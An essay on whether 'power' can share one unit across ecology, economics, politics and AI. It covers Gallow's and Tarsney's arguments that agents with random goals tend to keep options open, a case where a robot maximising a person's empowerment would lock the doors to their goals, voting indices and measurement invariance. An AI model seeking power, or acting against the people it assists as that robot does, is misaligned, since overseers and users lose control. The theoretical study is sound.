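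This kind of agreement can be very unlikely to happen by chance. Three species have three possible family trees, since any two may be the closest pair. There are 15 possible trees for four species, 105 for five and 34,459,425 for ten. If anatomy and DNA each gave a random tree for ten species, the two trees would match about once in 34 million tries. Unrelated animals can also come to look alike by living alike, as sharks and dolphins do, so chance is not the only alternative to common descent. But a shared way of life would not explain why DNA should give the same tree as anatomy.

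The evidence for common descent is strong without a common number because each family tree rules out millions of others. A prediction that agents will move towards more power rather than less rules out only half the possibilities.

### The corresponding claim about power

The claim about power is that, in each field, agents with varied goals move towards positions that leave more options open. An ecologist might rank plants by the soils in which their seeds can grow, and an economist might rank firms by the markets they could enter within a year, without anyone having to convert soils into markets. Each field also needs only a partial order, such as Tarsney's inclusion, with no prediction about pairs of positions that the order cannot rank.

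Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives a reason to expect such a tendency. He asks what we could predict about a superintelligent AI if its desires were drawn at random. In a single choice between two acts, we could predict nothing, because random desires are as likely to favour one act as the other. But a bias appears when one choice leads to another. Suppose an agent sees a different prize on each of five days and must either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. If its desires for the five prizes are independent and follow the same distribution, the first prize is its favourite with probability 1/5. Waiting keeps the other four available, so the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5.

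This bias does not always favour what people would call power. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. Other things being equal, an agent with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play than to stay safe, because playing can lead to more choices later. An economist would hardly say that a firm behaving this way was gaining power. Researchers in each field must therefore specify which options count before they look at the results.

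### How much a shared direction proves

Suppose the general claim is false and that, in each field, agents are as likely to move towards fewer options as towards more. Three independent fields would still all show the predicted direction with probability (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. If the claim, when true, makes that result certain, then someone who gave it a probability of 0.2 beforehand should now give it

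0.2 / (0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67.

This is a real gain, but it leaves a 1 in 3 chance that the claim is false.

Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number, N, lie within about a tenth of a factor of ten on a logarithmic scale. Suppose again that each method could have given any value within ten powers of ten, all equally likely on that scale. The observed spread then covers a fraction w = 0.01 of the range. The chance that n independent values all fall within some window of that width is

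nwⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1)wⁿ.

The earlier estimate showed that thirteen values of N would almost never agree this closely by luck, but a fairer comparison for three fields is three values. Three values would agree this closely by luck about once in 3,400 tries. That figure depends on the assumed range. If physicists had already known N to within one power of ten, w would be 0.1 and the chance would be 1 in 36, still much lower than 1 in 8. The calculation also assumes that the methods do not share their errors. If the thirteen methods amounted to only two independent ones, the chance of agreement over the wider range would be about 1 in 50.

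The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967) that more precise measurement increases the gap between the two kinds of evidence. When physicists measure more precisely, they narrow the window that a prediction must hit. If three values of N had to agree ten times more closely, the chance of their agreeing by accident would fall from 1 in 3,400 to about 1 in 330,000. Directional predictions do not become harder, because two groups almost never have exactly the same average score, and a large enough study will find that one is higher. Meehl concluded that even a worthless theory has about a one-half chance of predicting the right direction. A study of a million firms could establish which way firms move, but a theory that guessed the direction would still have about a one-half chance of being right.

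Swoyer and Monson (1975) noted that Meehl's contrast is between directional and numerical predictions, not simply between psychology and physics. An economist who predicted an amount would also benefit from better data.

One half may be too low an estimate of the chance that a predicted direction appears when the general claim is false. Trafimow (2023), in *The power of directional predictions in psychology*, argues that the strength of such a test depends partly on how obvious the prediction is. Most people would guess that a firm prefers to have more markets open to it. If each of three directions independently had a 90 per cent chance of appearing even if the general claim were false, all three would appear 73 per cent of the time.

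### Predicting an order or a curve

Economists and ecologists could make riskier predictions without inventing a unit of power. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, compares many tests in psychology to judging a theory of the weather by whether it rains more in April than in May. A better theory would predict how many inches of rain will fall on particular days. When a theory cannot predict amounts, Meehl recommends predicting a rank order or the shape of a curve.

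One of his examples comes from the study of glowing cavities. Under Wien's law, the radiated energy at each wavelength, multiplied by the fifth power of the wavelength, depends only on the product of wavelength and temperature. Measurements at different temperatures should therefore all fall on one curve. Physicists could see that they did, although they could not yet derive a formula for the curve from theory.

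A similar test of power could use an order. Suppose a researcher finds five positions, each of which offers everything the previous one does and something more. Agents choose between each position and the same alternative. Anyone who prefers one position to the alternative should also prefer the next, so the share of agents who choose the position should never fall along the order. If the five shares came in a random order, with no ties, they would rise at every step with probability 1/120, and three independent fields would all pass by luck about once in 1.7 million tries.

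The claim could also predict a curve. Suppose one position offers k outcomes with certainty and the alternative offers one other outcome. If the agents' desires for the outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, an agent's favourite is among the k with probability k/(k + 1), so the shares should be 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6 as k rises from 1 to 5. The ecologist and the economist could plot their results on one graph without measuring power in bits or any other unit.

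This prediction could fail for reasons that have little to do with power. If the economist counts two almost identical markets as separate outcomes, k rises but the firms' choices barely change. The prediction could also fail because real desires are seldom independent. The rising order is a safer prediction because it does not depend on how anyone counts outcomes, but it is also easier to guess, since we expect agents to prefer a position that gives them everything they had and more. The chance of 1 in 1.7 million therefore makes the test look more impressive than it is.

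### Is power useful by definition?

Gallow goes further and argues that some claims about power are true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without drawbacks, then having more of it must be useful. He adds that birthday candles are also useful in this sense if they have no drawbacks, but nobody concludes that intelligent machines will carry them.

Gallow's objection applies to agreement across fields, though he was not discussing it. If a biologist and an economist both report that all bachelors are unmarried, their agreement follows from the meaning of "bachelor" and is not evidence of a common tendency. Similarly, if "power" simply meant something that agents have reason to value, their agreement that agents value power would not be evidence of a common tendency.

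Tarsney quotes Gallow's objection and replies that his results are elementary but not empty. Gallow's definition depends on a particular agent's ends, whereas Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries available to an agent, whatever its ends. His theorems are tautologies only in the sense that all mathematical truths might be. They also give a single account of claims about survival, information and, with more idealisation, resources.

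They have consequences for behaviour too, because an agent may accept a cost or a risk to reach a position with more options. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6 and a larger one at 0.8. To reach the larger position it must accept a probability p of an outcome worth 0. It should take the risk if

0.8(1 − p) > 0.6,

that is, if p is below 0.25. An agent with other goals would have a different limit. If the smaller set of lotteries lies wholly inside the larger one, without touching its edge, every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk to get the larger set.

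Tarsney's reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it also changes what agreement would show. His theorems apply to agents that maximise expected utility, and only observation can show whether plants and firms behave this way. Agreement between ecology and economics would be evidence that both act as if they maximised expected utility. Someone could accept this and still deny that plants and firms share a quantity called power.

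Gallow also distinguishes what is useful to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Researchers who want to know whether agents seek power must therefore observe what the agents give up to get power.

### Fields that share a bias

Examples such as a weed that takes over a field or a firm that buys its rivals make the claim attractive. But power-seeking is easy to see in these cases, and few people write about weeds that don't spread.

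Suppose that only half the agents in each field seek more options, but researchers are nine times as likely to report on those that do. Then 90 per cent of the reported cases involve power-seeking. One reported case from each of three fields will all show it with probability 0.73, compared with 0.125 if there were no reporting bias. The researchers all tend to notice the same kind of agent, even if they have never read one another's work, so their evidence is less independent than it looks. Gallow similarly warns against judging an alien intelligence by the few desires and decisions that "spring to mind", since these are likely to be human ones.

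Researchers can reduce this bias by choosing their cases before they know how the agents behave. An economist could follow every firm registered in a given year, and an ecologist could follow every seedling in a plot. A computer scientist could keep the results of every training run, including the uninteresting ones.

Survival can produce the same pattern even when the list of living agents is complete. Suppose 100 firms choose their positions at random, so that 50 can sell in many markets and 50 in only one. During a bad decade, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second survive. Of the surviving firms, 80 per cent can sell in many markets, although no firm ever moved towards more options. A drought could produce the same pattern among plants.

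A defender can reply that survival is a common cause. If having more options helps plants and firms last, the agreement between fields is not a coincidence. This is plausible, but it explains only which agents remain, not what agents try to get. To tell whether agents seek options or just survive because they have them, researchers would need to record each agent's starting position and every later move, and include the agents that disappeared.

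### Results that would count against the claim

The claim has many apparent counterexamples. Some cave fish have lost their eyes, tapeworms have no gut, and firms sell profitable divisions to concentrate on one business. A defender can answer that eyes use energy and that a cave fish gains more than it loses by not having them. Gallow mentions similar drawbacks for people, since more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful. Any of these explanations could be right, but if researchers can always find one afterwards, no observation will count against the claim.

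Meehl describes the same problem in psychology. A researcher tests a theory together with other assumptions, for example about whether a questionnaire works. When the prediction fails, the researcher can blame the assumptions and keep the theory. Meehl thought that a correct numerical prediction could support the theory and the assumptions together, because errors in both would rarely cancel so exactly. A correct directional prediction gives much weaker support, because a wrong theory of power combined with a wrong estimate of costs could still predict the right direction half the time.

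Researchers in each field would therefore have to fix the ranking, the list of agents and the costs before looking at the results. The table gives a simple test for each of three fields, in which the larger choice contains everything in the smaller one and costs the same.

| Field | Choice | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Animal behaviour | Rats that want different foods choose between a corridor to one food and an equally long corridor to that food and three others | The rats take the second corridor no more than half the time |
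| Economics | Firms with different plans choose between a lease for storage only and a lease at the same rent that allows any use | The firms take the second lease no more than half the time |
| Computer science | Programs trained on different rewards choose between a door to one room and a door to that room and several others | The programs take the second door no more than half the time |

If the four foods are equally popular, three quarters of the rats need the second corridor. The others can reach their food by either corridor and, if they pick at random, half of them will also take the second. The expected share taking the second corridor is therefore 7/8, and a result near 1/2 would be a clear failure of the prediction. A harder test would be to lengthen the second corridor and predict how much farther each rat would walk.

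These tests also require agents with varied goals, which are much easier to find in some fields than others. A programmer can train copies of one program on a thousand different rewards. An economist can compare firms with charities and government agencies, though all of them need money. An ecologist studying weeds has a harder task, because natural selection favours any weed that leaves more offspring, and it is not clear what a weed with a different goal would be.

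## Whether existing measures agree or convert into one another

Biologists, economists and political scientists already publish numbers for the power of crabs, firms, voters and states. These numbers could differ and still fit a common scale if researchers could convert one into another as easily as they convert 40 degrees Celsius into 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Researchers could then start using the scale and argue about its foundations later.

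### Two scores for the same choice

POWER and empowerment both apply to an agent that can reach any of k final outcomes with certainty and stay there. Its empowerment is log₂ k bits. If the outcomes' rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its POWER approaches the average value of the highest reward as the discount factor nears 1, because the time the agent takes to reach the outcome with that reward stops mattering. The chance that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the highest reward averages the area under 1 − xᵏ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(k + 1), or k/(k + 1).

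| Outcomes, k | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 2.81 |

POWER and empowerment put the three agents in the same order, but they differ in the relative sizes of the gaps between agents, which Celsius and Fahrenheit never do for temperatures. Going from 1 outcome to 3 adds 0.25 to POWER and 1.58 bits to empowerment, while going from 3 to 7 adds 0.125 and 1.22 bits. The first step is therefore twice as large as the second in POWER, but only 1.3 times as large in empowerment.

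The conversion here is nonlinear. If an agent's POWER is p, it has k = p/(1 − p) outcomes available, and its empowerment is log₂[p/(1 − p)] bits. This formula depends on how the rewards are distributed, so it is not a general bridge between the two measures. If each reward is instead 0 or 1 with equal probability, POWER becomes 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. An agent with three outcomes then has a POWER of 0.875, which the formula converts to 2.81 bits, although the agent's empowerment is still 1.58 bits.

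When outcomes are uncertain, no formula can convert average reward into empowerment, even if everyone agrees on the rewards. The civil servant might be able to strike one of four cities off a lottery, or she might instead be able to raise one city's chance to 1/2. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the four cities are worth 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5 on average, from worst to best. Striking off the worst city gives an average reward of (2/5 + 3/5 + 4/5)/3 = 0.6. Raising the best city's chance gives 1/2 × 4/5 + 1/6 × (1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5), which is also 0.6. But her empowerment is 0.42 bits in the first case and 0.21 bits in the second, so the same average reward corresponds to two different values of empowerment.

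The measures also treat time differently. Suppose an agent can step from its home into any of four rooms but must return home after each visit. Its empowerment is 2 bits over an odd number of steps, because it could end up in any of the rooms, and 0 over an even number, because it must end up at home. POWER settles at 0.65 for the same agent, halfway between the average reward at home (0.5) and the average reward in the room it finds most rewarding (0.8). Turner and colleagues use a similar example to argue against empowerment, which requires someone to choose how many steps ahead to look.

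Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment can miss control along the way. Suppose one traveller chooses between two towns for lunch, and that choice also determines which of two other towns she reaches for dinner. A second traveller chooses her lunch town and her dinner town separately. Each has 1 bit of empowerment over her location at lunch and 1 bit over her location at dinner, but the second can choose among four combinations of towns and the first among only two. Counting whole journeys instead of end points would fix this, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

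### Three voters and two indices

Political scientists have long had two popular measures of voting power. Suppose A has two votes, B and C have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. The Shapley–Shubik index gives A 2/3 of the power and the others 1/6 each. The normalized Banzhaf index gives A 3/5 and the others 1/5 each.

In the Shapley–Shubik index, the voters join in support of the motion one at a time, in random order. The voter who brings the total to at least three is the pivot. A is the pivot when A joins second or third, which happens in four of the six possible orders. When A joins first, the next voter is the pivot.

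The Banzhaf index does not depend on the order in which members join a coalition. It is based on how many winning coalitions would lose if a given member left. The winning coalitions are A with B, A with C, and A with both. Each of them would lose without A, while only the coalition of A and B would lose without B, and only the coalition of A and C would lose without C. The counts for A, B and C are therefore 3, 1 and 1, and dividing each by their total of 5 gives index values of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

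In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin showed that the two ways of counting correspond to two assumptions about how people vote. Suppose first that every voter has the same probability p of voting yes on a given motion, and that p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A's vote decides the result unless B and C both vote no, which has probability (1 − p)². Averaging 1 − (1 − p)² over all values of p gives 2/3, A's Shapley–Shubik index. If instead each voter independently votes yes with probability 1/2, A's vote decides the result with probability 3/4, and B's and C's with probability 1/4 each. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5.

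A's chance of deciding the vote was higher under independence, at 3/4 against 2/3, until dividing by the sum reversed the comparison. Felsenthal and Machover (2005), in *Voting power measurement*, argue that researchers wrongly treated influence like a payoff that players can divide among themselves. For example, when three people vote independently by majority rule, each has a 1/2 chance of deciding the result. If they need unanimity, the chance falls to 1/4. Dividing by the sum gives each person 1/3 in both cases.

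The Shapley–Shubik and normalized Banzhaf indices can differ widely. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes the Shapley–Shubik index as a key tool for studying who controls companies. *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), gives the example of a shareholder who owns 40 per cent of a company, while 600 others own 0.1 per cent each. Her Shapley–Shubik index is 400/601, or about 2/3. But if the small shareholders vote independently, about half of them will favour any motion, and her 40 per cent will almost always decide the result, so her normalized Banzhaf index is almost 1. For the President of the United States, the Shapley–Shubik index is the higher of the two. HKUST puts his Shapley–Shubik index in passing laws at 0.16, while his normalized Banzhaf index is about 0.04. No fixed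 factor could convert Shapley–Shubik scores into Banzhaf scores, because it would have to raise the shareholder's score and lower the President's.

The indices rank voters in the same order in any vote that depends only on weights and a quota, because a voter with more votes can replace one with fewer in any winning coalition and the coalition still wins. This replacement test is the same sort of comparison as inclusion.

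Evidence can help choose between the indices. Petróczy and Csató (2023), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, prefer the Shapley–Shubik index because they think member states tend to like the same proposals. Voting records could show whether member states do. The choice between POWER and empowerment is harder to settle with evidence, because the two measures would differ even if everyone knew exactly how the agent would behave.

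### Nine bits of empowerment and no attainable goal

Individual power and empowerment look more compatible, since both are measured in bits. Without discounting, both equal log₂ k if an agent can reach any of k outcomes with certainty and each outcome is one of its possible goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines how the two measures relate outside this simple case.

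They imagine a person who is pursuing one of N goals, all equally likely, while a robot assistant controls part of the surroundings. An observer watches what happens and tries to work out which goal the person has. Goal revelation is the average amount of information, in bits, that the observer gains about the goal. Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by the person's actions ≤ empowerment.

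Here empowerment covers the whole sequence of states, as in the repair for the two travellers. It is the most information the person's actions could carry under any way of acting, so their actual behaviour cannot carry more. Goal revelation cannot exceed the information in the actions, because the person's goal affects the world only through what the person does.

The floor takes more work. Assume that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. An observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained will then be right at least as often as the person succeeds. If individual power is I, the observer's chance of error, x, is at most 1 − 2ᴵ/N. A result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are this good, and it gives the floor

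B = log₂ N − h(x) − x log₂(N − 1),

where x takes its largest allowed value and h(x) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability x. If B would be negative, or if the guesses are no better than chance, the floor is 0.

For example, if there are two goals and the person can attain either with probability 0.9, the observer errs at most one time in ten. The floor B is then 1 − h(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, while the actual goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that pursuing either goal produces the other, an observer who knows about the swap can still tell which goal the person wanted, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the person never attains that goal, so B falls to 0.

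Empowerment can even rank two situations in the opposite order from individual power. Suppose a room has seven lamps and four doors, and each door leads to one of a person's four goals. In the first arrangement, the lamps work but the doors are locked. At each of three steps, the person can flip one lamp or do nothing, which gives eight choices per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but no goal is attainable. In the second arrangement, the lamps are dead, but the person can open any one door at any of the three steps, or none at all. This allows 13 courses of events, so empowerment is only log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. All four goals are now attainable with certainty and individual power is 2 bits, but a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first arrangement and lock the doors.

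Someone who cares about patterns of light might object that the list of goals should include the lamp patterns, in which case individual power would count them too. That is a reason to think empowerment measures something, but it doesn't make the scores convertible. To convert 9 bits of empowerment into individual power, we would have to know which of the person's possible effects on the world were also possible goals.

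### Fifty thousand random states

Those examples were built to make the measures disagree, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also ran a simulation with random states. They generated 1,000 environments of 50 states each. In every state an agent could choose among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was also a goal, and the agent always chose the action most likely to produce the goal it wanted.

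The three scores compared in the simulation were empowerment, goal revelation and B, a lower bound on individual power. B averaged 0.27 bits, while individual power averaged 1.23 bits. But in this simulation B always rises when individual power does, so both rank the states in the same order.

Kendall's τ compares two orders by taking the share of pairs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. The average τ within an environment was 0.75 for empowerment and goal revelation, 0.62 for goal revelation and the floor, and 0.58 for empowerment and the floor. A τ of 0.58 means the two scores order about one pair in five differently.

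The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, so the scores are clearly related. Even when the top states differed, they were usually close in rank. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

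Ruiz-Serra and colleagues caution that the set-up favours agreement. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless lamps, and no wires are crossed. Agreement also fell as the environments grew, with τ for empowerment and goal revelation dropping from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. An ecosystem or an economy has far more than eight outcomes, and most of what an agent can affect in one is irrelevant to its goals. The paper is a preprint, and it discloses that Anthropic's Claude models drafted the text and carried out the derivations. The small examples with lamps and wires are easy to check by hand, but the theorem deserves an independent check.

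### Crabs, firms and states

The measures discussed so far apply to the same agent, but measures from different fields rarely do. Each also has its own formula and comparison group.

Biologists often estimate fighting ability from the results of fights. In one common model, an animal with ability a beats one with ability b with probability a/(a + b). A crab with ability 3 has a three in four chance of beating a crab with ability 1. Multiplying every ability by ten changes none of these chances, so only the ratios between abilities have meaning. If crabs from two bays have never fought each other or a shared opponent, nobody can tell from the results whether a 3 from one bay would beat a 3 from the other.

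Dominance scores describe an animal's record within its group. One of them, David's score, starts with w, the sum of the proportions of fights an animal wins against each opponent. A second sum, w₂, multiplies each proportion by that opponent's own w, so beating a frequent winner counts for more. Losses give l and l₂ in the same way, and the score is w + w₂ − l − l₂. A hen that always beats every other hen scores 6 in a flock of four and 45 in a flock of ten, though she may be no stronger in the larger flock.

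Economists often measure a firm's market power by the index that Abba Lerner proposed in 1934, (P − c)/P, where P is the price and c is the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by ε per cent. Selling one more unit then adds only P(1 − 1/ε) to revenue, because the firm has to lower its price slightly on every unit to sell it. A firm that maximises profit sets this equal to c, so its Lerner index is 1/ε. The index measures power over one price, so a small firm can score higher than a much richer one. A village pharmacy that sells a product for $10 and has a cost of $6 has an index of 0.4. A supermarket chain with the same price and a cost of $9.50 has an index of 0.05, although it could easily afford to buy the pharmacy.

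The best-known index of state power comes from the Correlates of War project, a long-running collection of data on wars. The index averages a state's shares of six world totals: population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state with shares of 5, 4, 10, 12, 30 and 5 per cent scores 0.11. The equal weights are a convention, as nobody has shown that one per cent of the world's iron and steel production adds as much to a state's power as one per cent of the world's military personnel.

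| Measure | Formula | Unit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting ability | a beats b with probability a/(a + b) | None; only ratios matter | Animals linked by fights |
| David's score | w + w₂ − l − l₂ | None | Animals in one group |
| Lerner index | (P − c)/P | None | A firm that charges c |
| National capability | Average of six shares | Share of world total | All states in the same year |

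Some of these measures can be expressed in the same unit but still describe different things. A crab with eight times its rival's ability is log₂ 8 = 3 bits ahead, and a traveller who can choose among eight cities has 3 bits of empowerment. The crab's 3 bits describe the odds in a fight, while the traveller's describe a number of destinations. Similarly, torque and energy can both be measured in newton metres, but they are different quantities and can't be meaningfully added.

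Some of the measures cannot show a general gain in power. The capability scores of all states add up to 1 every year, so one state's score can rise only if another's falls. David's scores add up to 0 in every group of animals, so the average animal's score never changes. The Lerner index, by contrast, can rise for every firm at once.

The probability of attaining a goal is still the best candidate for linking the fields' measures. A crab's fighting ability already gives one such probability, since it predicts how often the crab will beat a particular rival. That probability could be one entry in the crab's goal family, but its chances of finding food or a mate would require other measures. The Lerner index is some evidence of whether a firm can keep its price above cost, but little evidence of whether it can attain its other goals.

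The capability index is harder to convert because it adds up resources, not successes. Baldwin, in *Power and International Relations*, considers it more useful than most such indices because researchers usually apply it to military questions. Even on military questions, the same resources can lead to different results. Nuclear weapons may deter an attack but be of little or no use against insurgents. Converting a state's score into a probability of success would therefore require a different equation for each task.

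### What Joule measured

When James Joule began his experiments in the 1840s, heat and work also had separate units. Engineers measured work in foot-pounds, where one foot-pound is the work needed to lift a pound by one foot. They measured heat by how much it warmed a pound of water. Joule tried to find how many foot-pounds it took to warm a pound of water by 1°F.

Joule used several methods to measure the work needed to warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. He drove an electric generator and measured the heat from the current, forced water through narrow tubes, compressed air, and turned paddles in a tank. His early results ranged from about 770 to 890 foot-pounds. By 1850 he had refined the friction experiments and obtained about 773 with water, 774 with mercury and 775 with cast iron. The modern value is about 778.

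The agreement between routes matters more than the number. If the same work had produced more heat through a generator than through paddles, there would have been no single conversion rate, and heat and work could not have shared a unit. The result also predicted things Joule had not measured, such as that water at the bottom of a 160-foot waterfall should be about a fifth of a degree warmer than at the top.

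Power could face the same test. A million dollars may decide one election and make no difference to another, perhaps because the second candidate spent it badly. When heat leaked from Joule's tank, he could measure the loss and correct his result. An economist cannot do this for the candidate, because the lost influence does not turn up anywhere else to be measured.

Heat and work share a unit even though they do not convert freely. A steam engine turns only part of its heat into work, but the rest leaves as waste heat and the total stays the same, so engineers can measure both in one unit. Poor conversion in practice would not rule out a unit of power if a similar total existed, but no one has found one that stays constant when a politician spends money on votes.

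### Money and the cost of refusing

Some social scientists have thought that money, or something like it, could serve as a common unit. In 1963 the sociologist Talcott Parsons compared power to a currency that circulates through a society, though he did not supply a unit for measuring it. In his account, leaders can call on people to meet their obligations, much as a buyer can call on a seller to hand over goods. Force backs this power as gold once backed banknotes, and leaders whom people trust can make more commitments than they could enforce at once, just as a bank can lend more than it holds in its vault. The comparison helps to explain how a government's power can grow without anyone else losing power.

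John Harsanyi's 1962 proposal comes closer to a measurement. It includes two opportunity costs: what A gives up by using power over B, and what B gives up by refusing what A wants. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to move abroad or lose her job, and losing the job would cost her $30,000. She will move if moving costs her less than that. The same threat should also get her to work weekends or give up her office, as long as each costs her less than $30,000. The manager's power over quite different responses can therefore be expressed as one number, which Dahl's change in probability could not provide. If carrying out the threat would cost the manager $10,000 in recruitment, that figure can be reported alongside the engineer's $30,000.

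This is an improvement for people who trade in the same market, but it works less well when they differ in wealth. Losing $30,000 could ruin the engineer, while a billionaire would barely notice it, so threatening that loss gives much less control over the billionaire. We could instead measure the loss by how much each person minds it, but then dollars would no longer be the unit, and we would need a way to compare one person's distress with another's.

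Baldwin objects to the comparison with money. Money is the standard example of a fungible resource, one that works equally well for many purposes. Money, time and information are useful in many situations, but most other political resources are useful in fewer, and some turn into liabilities. A plane loaded with nuclear bombs may be worse than useless to a commander who needs conventional bombs immediately. A stock of weapons may deter one country and start an arms race with another. No exchange rate can represent this, because the same weapons would need a positive price in one case and a negative price in the other.

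Some scholars of international relations reply that power becomes more fungible as a state acquires more of it. Baldwin thinks this confuses having more resources with having more flexible ones. A rich person can buy more than a poor person, but a dollar buys the same things for both. His answer is persuasive for any single resource, but it leaves open whether a large collection of different resources is more flexible than a small one. If it is, a great power might be better placed in most disputes, though that would still only let us rank states by power.

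Another response is to measure a narrower kind of power. The political scientist John Mearsheimer treats power as the currency of international politics, but he measures it mainly by armies and their ability to conquer and hold land. Baldwin credits him with making his assumptions explicit. Two analysts who accept those assumptions can use his scale to compare Russia with France and argue about the evidence, but they can't use it to measure power in a trade dispute, let alone the power of a firm.

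Biologists can measure how a fight sets a crab back by estimating how many fewer offspring it will leave if it loses a claw or spends the afternoon fighting instead of feeding. Natural selection acts on both the injury and the lost feeding time through their effect on offspring, so biologists can meaningfully compare the two, just as economists can use market prices to compare a haircut with a meal. But no similar process relates a crab's offspring to a firm's dollars.

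## What must stay the same across domains before scores can be compared

Psychologists face a similar problem when they compare groups of people. Suppose a depression questionnaire includes a question about how badly people sleep. Parents of newborns sleep badly whether or not they are depressed, so they score higher than equally depressed people without babies. A questionnaire has measurement invariance if its scores relate to the underlying quantity, here depression, in the same way in every group being compared. For power, the groups would be domains such as animals, firms and computer programs.

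### A higher score for half the power

The usual model of a score is

score = intercept + loading × underlying quantity + error.

The intercept is the score we would expect if the underlying quantity were zero. The loading is how much the score rises for each extra unit. The error covers everything else, such as luck, and averages zero. On the question about sleep, new parents have a higher intercept than other people. A question about crying might have a larger loading in a country where people cry openly, because scores there would rise faster as depression deepened.

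Now suppose researchers have an index of power for each of two domains. In domain A the intercept is 0 and the loading is 1. In domain B the intercept is 1 and the loading is 2. An agent in A has 3 units of power and an agent in B has 1.5. Leaving out error, their scores are

A: 0 + 1 × 3 = 3

B: 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 4.

The agent in B has half as much power but a higher score. Anyone who knows the intercept and loading for B can calculate the agent's power from its score, since (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. So the intercepts and loadings can differ between domains, as long as researchers know them. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in both, and Perrin's bridging equations converted much less similar readings into one quantity. Psychologists seldom know the true intercepts and loadings, so they test whether these are the same in each group.

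### Four levels of invariance

Psychologists usually test for invariance in stages, and each stage permits more comparisons than the one before. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* describes the usual order and the rule that researchers stop at the first stage that fails.

| Level | What must match across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators reflect which underlying quantity | The structure, but no amounts |
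| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences within groups, spreads, and relationships with other variables |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The groups' average amounts |
| Strict | The error variances as well | The spread and reliability of the raw scores |

Configural invariance would fail if a firm's cash, staff and patents all reflected one ability, while a crab's claws reflected an ability to fight and its shell a separate ability to hide. Researchers could not then compare scores across groups at all, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains for questionnaires.

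With metric invariance, a gain of one unit in the underlying quantity raises the score by the same amount in each domain. If that amount, called the loading, is 2 in both domains, an agent whose score rises by 6 has gained 3 units in either domain, even if the intercepts differ. Researchers could then compare how fast firms and crabs gain power. To compare the average power of firms and crabs, they also need equal intercepts, which is scalar invariance.

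Equal error variances matter when researchers use raw scores. If the index for firms is much noisier than the one for crabs, firms will seem to vary more in power even if they don't. The type of indicator matters too. Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, show that scalar invariance supports comparisons of average scores when the indicators are continuous, but only partly when each indicator has a few ordered values, such as "never", "sometimes" and "often".

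Comparing one firm with one crab is harder than comparing averages. In *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, Sočan asks when two people from different groups with the same score also have the same expected amount of the underlying trait. Scalar invariance is not enough, because the groups must also have equal averages and equally reliable scores. Suppose two groups average 50 and 60 on a test, and real differences account for 80 per cent of the variance in scores within each group. Someone from the first group who scores 60 was probably a little lucky, and our best estimate of their true score is 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 58. For someone from the second group with the same score, the best estimate is 60. Sočan notes that such effects can be small, as this one is, but the gap grows as the difference between the group averages increases.

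### Why crabs and firms cannot be tested this way

A test of invariance needs indicators that the groups share. Suppose an ecologist has three indicators of power in crabs and assumes that they rise and fall together because of one underlying quantity. The covariance of any two indicators is then the product of their loadings and the variance of that quantity. If the three covariances are 6, 8 and 12, the loadings could be 2, 3 and 4 with a variance of 1, or 1, 1.5 and 2 with a variance of 4. The ecologist therefore can't tell from the covariances whether the crabs differ a little in power and the indicators are sensitive, or the crabs differ a lot and the indicators are insensitive.

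Within one group, the ecologist can choose a unit. Psychologists can measure two groups of people in the same unit if both groups answer the same questions and at least one question is assumed to have the same loading in both. The ecologist and the economist have no such question, because the claws measured in crabs and the patents counted for firms have no counterpart in the other field. The intercepts raise the same difficulty. An average score of 5 could come from an intercept of 5 and an average power of 0, or from an intercept of 1, a loading of 2 and an average power of 2.

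Some indicators, such as energy use, space occupied and lifespan, apply to both crabs and firms. But an aluminium smelter uses far more energy than a bank that could buy it, so the relation between energy and power varies even among firms. Researchers would have to show that an indicator relates to power in the same way in both domains before they could use it to connect them.

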